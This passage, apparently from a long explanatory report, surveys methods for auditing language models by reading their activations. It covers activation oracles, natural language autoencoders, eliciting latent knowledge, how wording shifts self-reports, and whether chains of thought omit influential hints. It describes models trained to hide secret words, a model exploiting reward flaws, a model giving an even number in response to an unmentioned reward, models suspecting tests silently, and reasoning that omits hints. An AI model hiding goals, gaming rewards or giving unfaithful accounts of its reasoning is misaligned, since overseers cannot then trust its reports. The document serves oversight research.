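| Yes-or-no questions | Texts from seven existing datasets | Whether a review is positive, a statement is true, and so on |
| Context prediction | 1 to 20 consecutive tokens of web text or chat | The 1 to 20 tokens before or after them |

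Context prediction made up about 600,000 of the examples. It needs no labels because the text contains the answer, so researchers can produce as many of these examples as they like. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

### What the oracles recover

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hold information that never appears in the text. Some of these models hint at a secret word without naming it. Others receive an encoded constraint on their reply and follow it without revealing it. A third group learned facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. For questions about her, the oracle received only the activations for "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles' training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

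| Hidden information | Activation Oracle (per cent correct) | Comparison (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21 | 4 (best other interpretability tool) |
| Hidden constraint | 59 | 52 (best other interpretability tool) |
| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14 | about 5 (same model without oracle training) |

On the invented people, an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, and more varied training data made no clear difference. These scores are low partly because the fine-tuned models had not learned the facts robustly. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than the best method that uses no activations. One such method has the model write the user's message, starting from "The secret is".

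An oracle can also read the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and asked the oracle what was happening in the text. It could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. An auditor with an earlier version of the loan network could use this method to look for what the latest round of training changed.

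### Answers that come from the text

An oracle is trained mostly to recover nearby words, and this may explain many of its successes. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call it text inversion when an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text. For example, if we give the oracle activations from just after the user's suggestion to refuse a loan, it can reconstruct the suggestion and answer that the suggestion had an influence, without having detected any influence.

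The publicly released oracles for the Qwen3 models were at or near chance on three tasks in which the nearby text doesn't help. In one, a model was about to answer an arithmetic problem and the oracle had to predict the answer. The oracle kept mentioning 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8,369. In another, a model had changed its answer to suit the user and then written a justification that didn't mention the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell these justifications from ones where the user had no influence.

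The remaining task used two versions of each problem, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers took activations from phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave both versions the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing fact.

The oracles seemed better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. In one example, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the researchers replaced that check with one of the last digit. The oracle read the activations for the same few tokens, and its explanation changed from algebraic identities to the units digit. But the words "units digit" came immediately before those tokens, so even this may have been text inversion.

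A reader can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what a Chinese model was withholding about censored topics, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. They recommend running every reader without activations as a control. For the loan network, we could also compare two applications where the user suggests a refusal, one where removing the suggestion changes the decision and one where it doesn't. If the reader reports an influence in both, it is probably reacting to the suggestion's presence in the text rather than its effect on the decision.

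Text inversion can't explain everything, though. In the secret-word task, the text never contains the word, and without activations the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 possible words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, tested four oracles on this task, and all did considerably better.

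### Vague answers and confident errors

Many answers are too vague to be right or wrong. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 transcripts of a model solving problems in mathematics, logic and physics, and a language model judged 49.4 per cent of the responses vague or generic. More specific answers often included invented details. For example, the oracle mentioned arranging the letters of "BANANA" when the model was counting the ways to arrange some plates in a circle.

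An oracle's answer looks the same whether or not the oracle has good grounds for it, so an auditor needs some measure of confidence. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

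where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total number. When they asked the oracle for Gemma-2-9B to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100, it wrote "100" practically every time. It was right only 21.7 per cent of the time, so its calibration error was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783.

They compared five ways of obtaining a score, with 6,000 questions for each oracle. The table shows the range over the four oracles for three of these methods. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the score doesn't distinguish them.

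| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy (per cent) | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number | 22–43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Listing the candidates also made the oracles more accurate. When they answered freely, most of their mistakes were words such as "secret" and "password", which weren't among the candidates. The oracles had therefore extracted more information from the activations than their free answers showed.

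An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest case and suggest sampling many answers and checking the most frequent ones first. If the auditor does have a list, perhaps from a grid of questions, the method always picks one of the candidates, so it will pick a wrong one if the real reason isn't on the list.

### Blind spots from training

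*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that a reader, or oracle, did worse when it had been trained on the network under investigation. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word named it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a copy that hid the same word named it only 35 per cent of the time.

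The blind spot was specific to the word the oracle had practised on. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle that had practised on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability, and the oracle that had practised on "moon" did the reverse. A probe on the oracle's later layers could still identify the word, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of its ability to name the word.

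Bersia and Gaintseva don't establish why this happens. One plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in every training example but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. A reader for the loan network could similarly learn to ignore an aim that is always present, which is the kind of aim an auditor wants to find. Training the reader on an earlier version of the network would help only if that version lacked the aim, and an auditor may have no such version if the network acquired the aim in its original training.

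The effect was smaller when the researchers had trained the copies to refuse all questions about their word, partly because every oracle read those copies less accurately. All the experiments used one model and a few words, so we don't know how common such blind spots are.

### Attempts to repair the oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed the training in four ways in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They thought the LatentQA questions encouraged guessing, since the activations often don't contain the answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new ones by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. Claude chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from that part's activations.

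The researchers also drew the context-prediction examples from the model's own reasoning instead of web text, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the injection. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 tests with a combined score adjusted for guessing. One test presents the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the answers differ, as they should if the oracle relies on more than the tokens themselves.

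The score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 with all four changes. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. A measure of how well the oracle avoids false statements rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. Specificity rose from 0.076 to only 0.205, so the answers were still often vague. Bauer and colleagues describe the improved oracle as marginally more capable and substantially more pleasant to use.

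They also argue that some earlier tests were unfair to the oracles. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which can make their accuracy look like chance. When asked whether a model had given in to its user, the original oracle was right half the time. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and these probabilities separated the two kinds of case with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Jakkli and colleagues had obtained only 0.60 by a similar measure in a small test, so the tendency to say "No" probably doesn't fully explain the poor results in earlier tests.

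Taking several samples helps here too. On a secret-word task, the oracle's answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 per cent of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of answers met that threshold. That leaves about 18 correct answers for every 100 questions instead of 47, but an auditor who can't check the answers may well prefer the smaller, more reliable set.

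It is still unclear how much the activations contribute. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a similar model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well. They are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence. Even if the result held up, reading activations could still show whether a particular state contained some information, but it would give no advantage over reading the transcript when monitoring a model.

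### Readers that take no question

A sparse autoencoder needs no question, because it breaks down every activation in the same way. It approximates an activation h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction learned in training, and each a is the strength of that feature, which is nearly always zero. Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most, and some concepts may have no feature at all.

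The result is a list of concepts, which may not distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". It also may not show who wants what, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. "The user wants the network to refuse" and "The network wants the user to refuse" could activate the same features for the user, the network, wanting and refusal.

A sentence can make that distinction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use text in place of the list of features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training aims to reduce the average squared error

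L = E |h − AR(z)|²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The verbaliser writes nonsense if training starts from an unmodified copy of the model, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. After that, the verbaliser gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use them, and the score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

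When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Most of the information must therefore be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code that only looks like English, which the two copies could in theory develop.

### What the descriptions reveal

Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line, before it had written the second, mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the model no longer ended its line with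 "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes.

In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included information that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations and changed the activations to match. After that, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, this result is good evidence that the description had captured something like a belief about the reward.

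The method has also helped to uncover a hidden aim. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave an auditing agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its reward, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The agent found this aim in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts when it had the method's descriptions but no access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting flaws in the reward.

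Descriptions also suggest that Claude often suspects a test without mentioning it. They contained signs of this in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding and on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. We shouldn't treat these percentages as measurements of belief, because a transcript counted if even one of 50 sampled descriptions showed a sign of suspicion. If one description in 200 showed such a sign by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 22 per cent of transcripts would count through these mistakes alone (1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22).

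The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are much rarer than that, at least on such text. The measure rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the activations towards suspicion of a test and fell when they steered them away from it. It also tended to fall when they made the tasks more realistic. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how often Claude believes it is being tested. Recognising a benchmark's format is also not quite the same as believing that one is being tested.

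The descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference wasn't consistent enough to use for checking individual claims.

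Researchers can check these claims against the text, but not claims about what the model believes or wants, and nobody knows whether the same rules of thumb apply to those. The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions include. In the altered Haiku model, descriptions of activations from just before the middle mentioned the scoring system, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. Each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, so it is impractical to cover every token of a long conversation.

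### What a question adds and what it costs

A reader that isn't given a question can describe something the researcher hadn't thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The reader's descriptions showed that Opus was treating the user as a Russian speaker from early in the message. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They doubt anyone would have thought to ask the right question. A direct question would also have suggested the answer to the reader.

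Suppose we initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the network represents the user as Russian. Suppose also that a reader that takes no question mentions Russian in 20 per cent of the cases where the network does represent the user as Russian, and in 1 per cent of the cases where it doesn't. A reader that we ask directly answers "yes" in 90 per cent of the first group of cases and 45 per cent of the second.

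| Result | Probability afterwards (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The reader mentions Russian without a question | 69 |
| The reader doesn't mention it | 8 |
| The reader answers "yes" to a direct question | 18 |
| The reader answers "no" to a direct question | 2 |

The unprompted mention is much stronger evidence than the "yes", but silence tells us hardly anything.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the approaches by training the verbaliser to answer questions. The verbaliser did better than a model with no earlier training on activations, though the less demanding exercise of predicting the preceding text often prepared a model about as well. The resulting models still made things up. One explained another model's response to a question about bypassing electronic locks by claiming that a brand name was meant to be memorable.

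### Learning to say what a human would believe

The answers a reader learns to give depend on what its training rewards. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how this could go wrong even if every training answer is correct. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some way.

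The obvious solution is to train a reporter that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can only grade its answers in situations they understand, so they train it on simple cases and hope it will be equally honest in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, whereas people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's representation and converts it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so training doesn't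 favour the translator. If people make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies those mistakes. After a theft that fools the camera, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator's answers depend only on the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers vary with the state but are no more informative than the simulator's.

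Text inversion closely resembles human simulation, because the reader recovers the text and answers as someone who had read it would. Some of the training data for Activation Oracles directly trains the reader to do this, because it consists of questions about whether statements are true, with answers taken from existing datasets. If the network under study has learned that one of those answers is wrong, the reader still learns to give the dataset's answer.

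The secret-word results show that current readers do more than this. A simulator given only the text named the word at most 5 per cent of the time, while the four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested were right between 22 and 43 per cent of the time without a list of candidates. But a hidden word is simple information that anyone would understand if told. On the harder tests, where a reader had to recognise that a user had influenced a model or that a model lacked a fact, results range from chance to moderately good. None of these experiments involves a network that understands its situation better than the people who grade the reader.

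Bauer and colleagues' questions depend less on human judgement because the answers come from what the model wrote next. They therefore cover only things the model goes on to reveal. If the loan network never writes that it is trying to please the user, no example of this kind will teach the reader model to report it.

Natural language autoencoders go further, since nobody grades the descriptions for truth after the initial summaries. If an activation represents tampering and the description omits it, the reconstruction should get worse. But the reconstructor is made from a copy of the model, so it may infer some of what the description omits. A description that lists the actions in the vault might let it infer the tampering and rebuild the activation, while a person reading the same description would notice nothing wrong. The descriptions also leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained,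 and that could include an important fact.

An auditor could test a reader for human simulation with cases that people once got wrong. Suppose a bank has forged payslips that its loan officers accepted and investigators later exposed. If the loan network refuses these applicants far more often than similar applicants with genuine payslips, it probably detects something about the forgeries. The auditor would keep these cases out of the reader's training and then ask the reader whether the network treated each payslip as genuine. A human simulator would answer "yes", as the officers would have.

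## Wording the questions and measuring the effect of asking

The wording of a question can affect the answer, whether the answer comes from the network itself or from an activation reader. "Why did you want to refuse this application?" assumes that the loan network wanted to refuse it. "Were you trying to help the applicant or the lender?" forces a choice between two goals when the network may have had neither. A question can also suggest a style of language. If we ask for a frank confession, the network will probably write something that sounds like one, whether or not it has anything to confess. Even a fair question is new input, so it can change the state we are asking about.

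Researchers who question people have the same problems. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites evidence that people's answers depend on a question's wording and context (Schwarz, 1999) and that asking people to report an emotion can change their physiological response to it (Kassam and Mendes, 2013). Better wording can help with the first problem, but the second requires a way to measure the emotion without asking.

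### One question in several frames

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) put ten statements about inner life into five frames, each with different wording around the statement. Šekrst sampled 25 continuations of each combination, so each frame's figure is based on 250 answers. Most of the results below come from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers published its intermediate versions and much of its training data. The table leaves out two frames, a story about a chatbot and a third-person report of what the model had said. For the other three, it shows how often the model denied having an inner life before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant.

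| What the model receives | Denials before assistant training (per cent) | Denials in the released model (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 41.2 | 58.8 |
| A statement that it has no inner life, then the question | 53.6 | 92.0 |
| A sentence about inner life, and a question about what produced it | 10.4 | 2.4 |

In the released model, the rates differ by 89.6 percentage points, but most of that isn't an effect of wording. It is unsurprising that the model rarely denies being conscious when asked what produced a sentence, because that is a different question. Only the first two rows contain different wordings of the same question, and their rates differ by 33.2 points. Šekrst compares this to experiments in which participants work out what the experimenter expects and answer accordingly.

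Asking for a particular form of answer also changed what the model said. When Šekrst asked "Are you conscious?", the released model denied it 23 times out of 25. When she asked for one word and no hedging, it denied it 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. Denials fell by 32 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points, so the change is unlikely to be chance. When she told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river or a jog through a park.

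The model's answers also depended on its chat template, the markers that software adds to a conversation to show whose turn it is. Without the template, denials in the second frame fell from 92.0 to 48.8 per cent, and claims of consciousness in response to the question alone rose from 8.0 to 32.4 per cent. Two researchers could therefore get different results from the same model and question because their software formats the conversation differently.

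Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection of web text and books similar to the one OLMo 2 first learned from. In the much smaller set of example dialogues that the developers used next, it appears about 2,664 times per billion. After later training, which rewarded preferred answers, the model claimed to be conscious less often when it received the question alone. But nobody who chose those dialogues or preferred those answers could check them against the model's internal states. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim of consciousness.

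This explains the form of the denials but doesn't rule out that an internal state contributes to them. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but in their case we have independent evidence that what they say depends on what they feel.

Wordings that are being compared should ask the same thing of the same addressee. Disagreement between the answers is then stronger evidence against an answer than agreement is for it. Answers that differ depend on something other than the attitude, while answers that agree may reflect either the attitude or training that taught the model to give one answer to every version. Šekrst cites work by DeTure (2026) that found denial to be a stable policy across 115 models.

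The models Šekrst tested have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and developers often train models to give particular answers about consciousness. A loan network has probably had no such training about postcodes, so the frame may affect its answers less, or in different ways.

### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

Changing the form of even a plain factual question can change a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, using 500 biographies and interviews for each person. They shuffled the facts so that a name gave no clue to the person's country or tastes. The models answered open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. On yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, they were right only about 55 per cent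 of the time.

To see how large this gap is, suppose a model uses the fact on a proportion k of the yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy would be

k + (1 − k)/2

If a model used the fact on yes-or-no questions as often as it answered the open questions correctly, k would be at least 0.8 and its accuracy would be at least 90 per cent. An accuracy of 55 per cent gives k = 0.10, so the models seem to have used what they had learned on only about one yes-or-no question in ten.

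It is doubtful that such a model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard for believing that Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey. Under that standard, a belief should show up in the answers to any question with the same content. The model may only tend to continue text about Maria Silva with "hockey", like the edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

But the model may also have the belief and be unable to use it to answer a yes-or-no question, which requires it to retrieve the sport and compare it with the one in the question before it writes anything. There is some evidence for this. With the Llama and Qwen models, Karvonen and colleagues' activation reader answered the yes-or-no questions more accurately than the fine-tuned models did, so the activations probably contained information that the models weren't using. However, the reader was trained on 336,000 yes-or-no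 examples, and its success doesn't show that the models could have used the information.

A researcher could test this by having the model name the sport first and then answer "yes" or "no". If its answers became accurate, the fact was available to the model, and the difficulty was answering in one step. The researcher could also ask the model to suggest a birthday present for Maria Silva, to see whether the fact affects more than direct answers about her. A model that passes both tests has something much closer to a belief than one that passes neither. If the results are mixed, the report can state that the model names hockey when asked for the sport but doesn't reliably reject other sports.

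This matters for a fixed list, which is often mostly yes-or-no questions. If we ask the loan network whether it took the applicant to be unemployed and it answers "no", we should also ask what it took the applicant's employment status to be.

### A question that moves the state

Martorell and Bianchi measured how much the question itself changes a model's state. They studied eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, on topics such as sourdough baking and a rough performance review.

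The researchers tracked four affective states: wellbeing (from sad to happy), interest, focus and impulsivity. To build the wellbeing probe, they had a model answer about 20 neutral questions, once instructed to be happy and once instructed to be sad. The probe's direction was the rescaled difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. They built the other three probes the same way. When they pushed the activations along these directions, a judge model recognised the intended change in the replies 63 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the state.

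After each reply, they added a rating question to a copy of the conversation, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?", and asked for only a number. They calculated the rating from the probability p(i) that the model gave to each digit i:

r = Σ i · p(i)

A model that would write "5" might get a rating of 5.29, which carries more information than the digit. The original conversation continued without the question, so the question didn't affect later turns.

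They read each probe over the reply before the question and again at the start of the answer to it. For comparison, they also read it at the start of the next ordinary reply in the original conversation. This is the same position in a message, but it follows the user's real next message instead of a rating question. The effect of asking is

(mean score at the start of the answer − mean score at the start of the next ordinary reply) / standard deviation of the scores for ordinary replies

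The median size of this shift was 3.1 standard deviations, both for these questions and for a neutral one about how long the last reply had been. So the shift doesn't depend much on whether the question is about feelings. On average, the questions made the models score as less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive. One possible reason is that every question required a bare number as the answer. When Martorell and Bianchi instructed a model to act bored, they included an instruction to keep its replies minimal, so the interest probe may partly respond to brevity.

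We can't correct for the effect of asking by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the question also changed which conversations had high scores and which had low ones. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, while scores after the question about feelings had a correlation of only 0.12 with those for the next ordinary reply.

The models' ratings were related mainly to the state after the question. Eight models and four states make 32 model-state pairs. The middle column of the table covers only the pairs in which higher probe scores went with significantly higher ratings.

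| When the probe was read | Variance in the rating it explained, significant pairs (per cent) | Variance explained, all 32 pairs (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| During the reply before the question | 2.0 (13 pairs) | 1.0 |
| At the start of the answer | 13.6 (19 pairs) | 8.4 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because it uses the same pairs both times. Even after the question, the probes leave most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. As a conversation went on, the models on average rated themselves as happier, more interested and more focused, but the probe scores for all three states fell.

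The ratings also weren't specific to the state in the question. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes, and the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 pairs. Random matching would give 8 on average. In Llama 8B, for example, the happiness rating was far more closely associated with the interest probe than with the wellbeing probe. A model's ratings of itself were also associated with its ratings of the user, almost as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant". The ratings may partly reflect a general impression of the conversation.

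### What steering adds

Martorell and Bianchi then tested whether the models use the states when they produce a rating, which these associations don't show. They steered the models by adding a probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, throughout the conversation and the rating question. The rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs and in the opposite way in two. On average, the difference between adding and subtracting was 2.1 points for happiness and about one point for each of the other states.

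So the ratings depend on something the probes measure, though some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi also steered along 20 random directions of the same size. The probe's direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones in only four of eight cases.

They then steered Llama 3B at different times. Steering towards focus throughout changed the focus rating by 2.75 points, and steering only from the question onwards changed it by 1.86. Steering only during the reply before the question changed it by 0.05, and doing the same for the other three states had practically no effect. The model hardly drew on its earlier activations when it answered, although it could in principle have done so. Asking the models how they had felt while writing their last reply raised the association between the rating and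 the earlier state by at most 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the two rise and fall together.

All these models are much smaller than today's leading systems. Larger models in the study didn't rate their earlier states any better, but the questions shifted their states slightly less. With only three Llama and four Gemma models of different sizes, we can't tell whether the shift would disappear in a much larger model.

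Linear probes may measure the emotion that a reply expresses rather than a state separate from it. A probe read at the start of the answer may also pick up the number the model is about to write, which would exaggerate how well the rating matches the state. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state and didn't let the models reason before answering. Either choice might have affected the ratings.

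We also can't assume that beliefs and goals shift as easily as moods. Martorell and Bianchi cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that models form their confidence in an answer while writing it and hold it until someone asks. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that asking for a confidence rating barely changed the probabilities of the answers to multiple-choice questions. Asking about the loan network's goal might therefore leave it unchanged, but an auditor should measure this.

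### A procedure for asking

To find out whether the user's suggestion affected the loan network's decision, an auditor should record the activations during the decision, before asking any questions, and apply any probe or activation reader to that recording. If the network's later answer conflicts with this reading, the question may have caused the difference.

The auditor should ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation that ends with the decision. In a single long interview, the network could simply keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. The auditor also could not separate the effect of one question from the effects of those before it.

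The auditor should use several paraphrases of each question and check that they mean the same thing. "Did the suggestion affect your decision?" and "Would you have decided differently without the suggestion?" are different questions, because a suggestion can make a refusal more likely without being decisive. At least one wording should reverse the meaning of "yes". The auditor should also present each wording with the answers in both orders, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024, cited by Martorell and Bianchi) found that models' answers to surveys depend on the order of the options.

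The results in the table are invented. Each figure is the probability of answering that the suggestion had an effect, which for the last question means answering "no".

| Question | "Yes" listed first | "No" listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user's suggestion affect your decision? | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Did the user's suggestion play any part in your decision? | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
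| Was your decision independent of the user's suggestion? | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Whichever answer comes first gains 0.20, and averaging the two orders cancels this out. The network also seems biased towards "yes" whatever the question. The first two questions average 0.675, and the reversed one averages 0.40. Giving the two kinds equal weight yields about 0.54. A simple average of the three questions would be 0.58, because the bias towards "yes" raises two of them.

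The auditor should also ask a neutral question in the same form, such as whether the application included a phone number. The auditor knows the right answer, so a wrong "yes" would be further evidence of a preference for "yes". If a probe shows the same shift after this question as after the one about the suggestion, the form of the question probably caused it, as in Martorell and Bianchi's experiment.

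For another comparison, the auditor could ask the same questions about a different assistant, described as having refused the same application after the same suggestion. If the network's answers about whether the suggestion affected that assistant's decision average 0.50, the difference from 0.54 is tiny compared with the differences between wordings, so the network may just be reporting what it expects of assistants in general.

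Three wordings, two orders and two subjects require 12 copies of the conversation, and asking the neutral question in both orders adds two more, for a total of 14. The answers are short, so this usually takes little compute even for a long list of questions. The report should include the average of 0.54, the range from 0.30 to 0.80, and the wordings that produced that range. An auditor who asked only the first question, with "yes" listed first, would have reported 0.80.

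## Checking for omissions

Suppose the loan network's report on a refusal lists a low income, a short credit history and an earlier default. All three influenced the decision, and the list looks complete. If the postcode also mattered, a tester couldn't tell that from the list and would have to discover it another way, such as by running an experiment.

Most research on omissions has looked at one kind of report, the chain of thought that a model writes before its answer. Nobody has to ask for it, so it avoids the problems with question wording. Many developers also hope to use it to monitor their models, which works only if it includes what influences their answers.

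### Planting a factor

The surest way to know about a factor is to add it. The tester first gives the model a question and records its answer, then asks again with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought names the hint. Over many questions, this gives

naming rate = (switches where the model names the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

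which is the recall for this one factor.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed a suggested answer to an expert, or arranged the answers in the examples so that their positions formed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the hints, but their explanations didn't mention the hints.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

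A model's switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, but got 16 of those right the second time. If the second attempt had included a hint to the right answer, a tester would have counted all 16 as hidden influence.

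To estimate how often the network's answers change by chance, the tester can repeat the questions without the user's suggestion. Suppose the network approved 1,000 loan applications, but refuses 100 of them when we add the suggestion. When we run the same applications again without it, the network refuses 30. The suggestion then accounts for only about 70 of the 100 refusals. If the network named the suggestion in 35 of its reports, the naming rate is about 50 per cent (35 of 70) rather than 35 per cent.

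The test also excludes cases where the answer stays the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67 to 76 per cent of cases despite a misleading hint, and often didn't mention the hint. Leaving out the hint is an omission only if the hint meets the inclusion criterion. With a threshold of 0.10, a suggestion that raises the probability of refusal from 0.60 to 0.80 would meet it, even though the model would most likely refuse either way. Measuring probabilities, or sampling each answer many times, would reveal such effects.

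### Which hints models leave out

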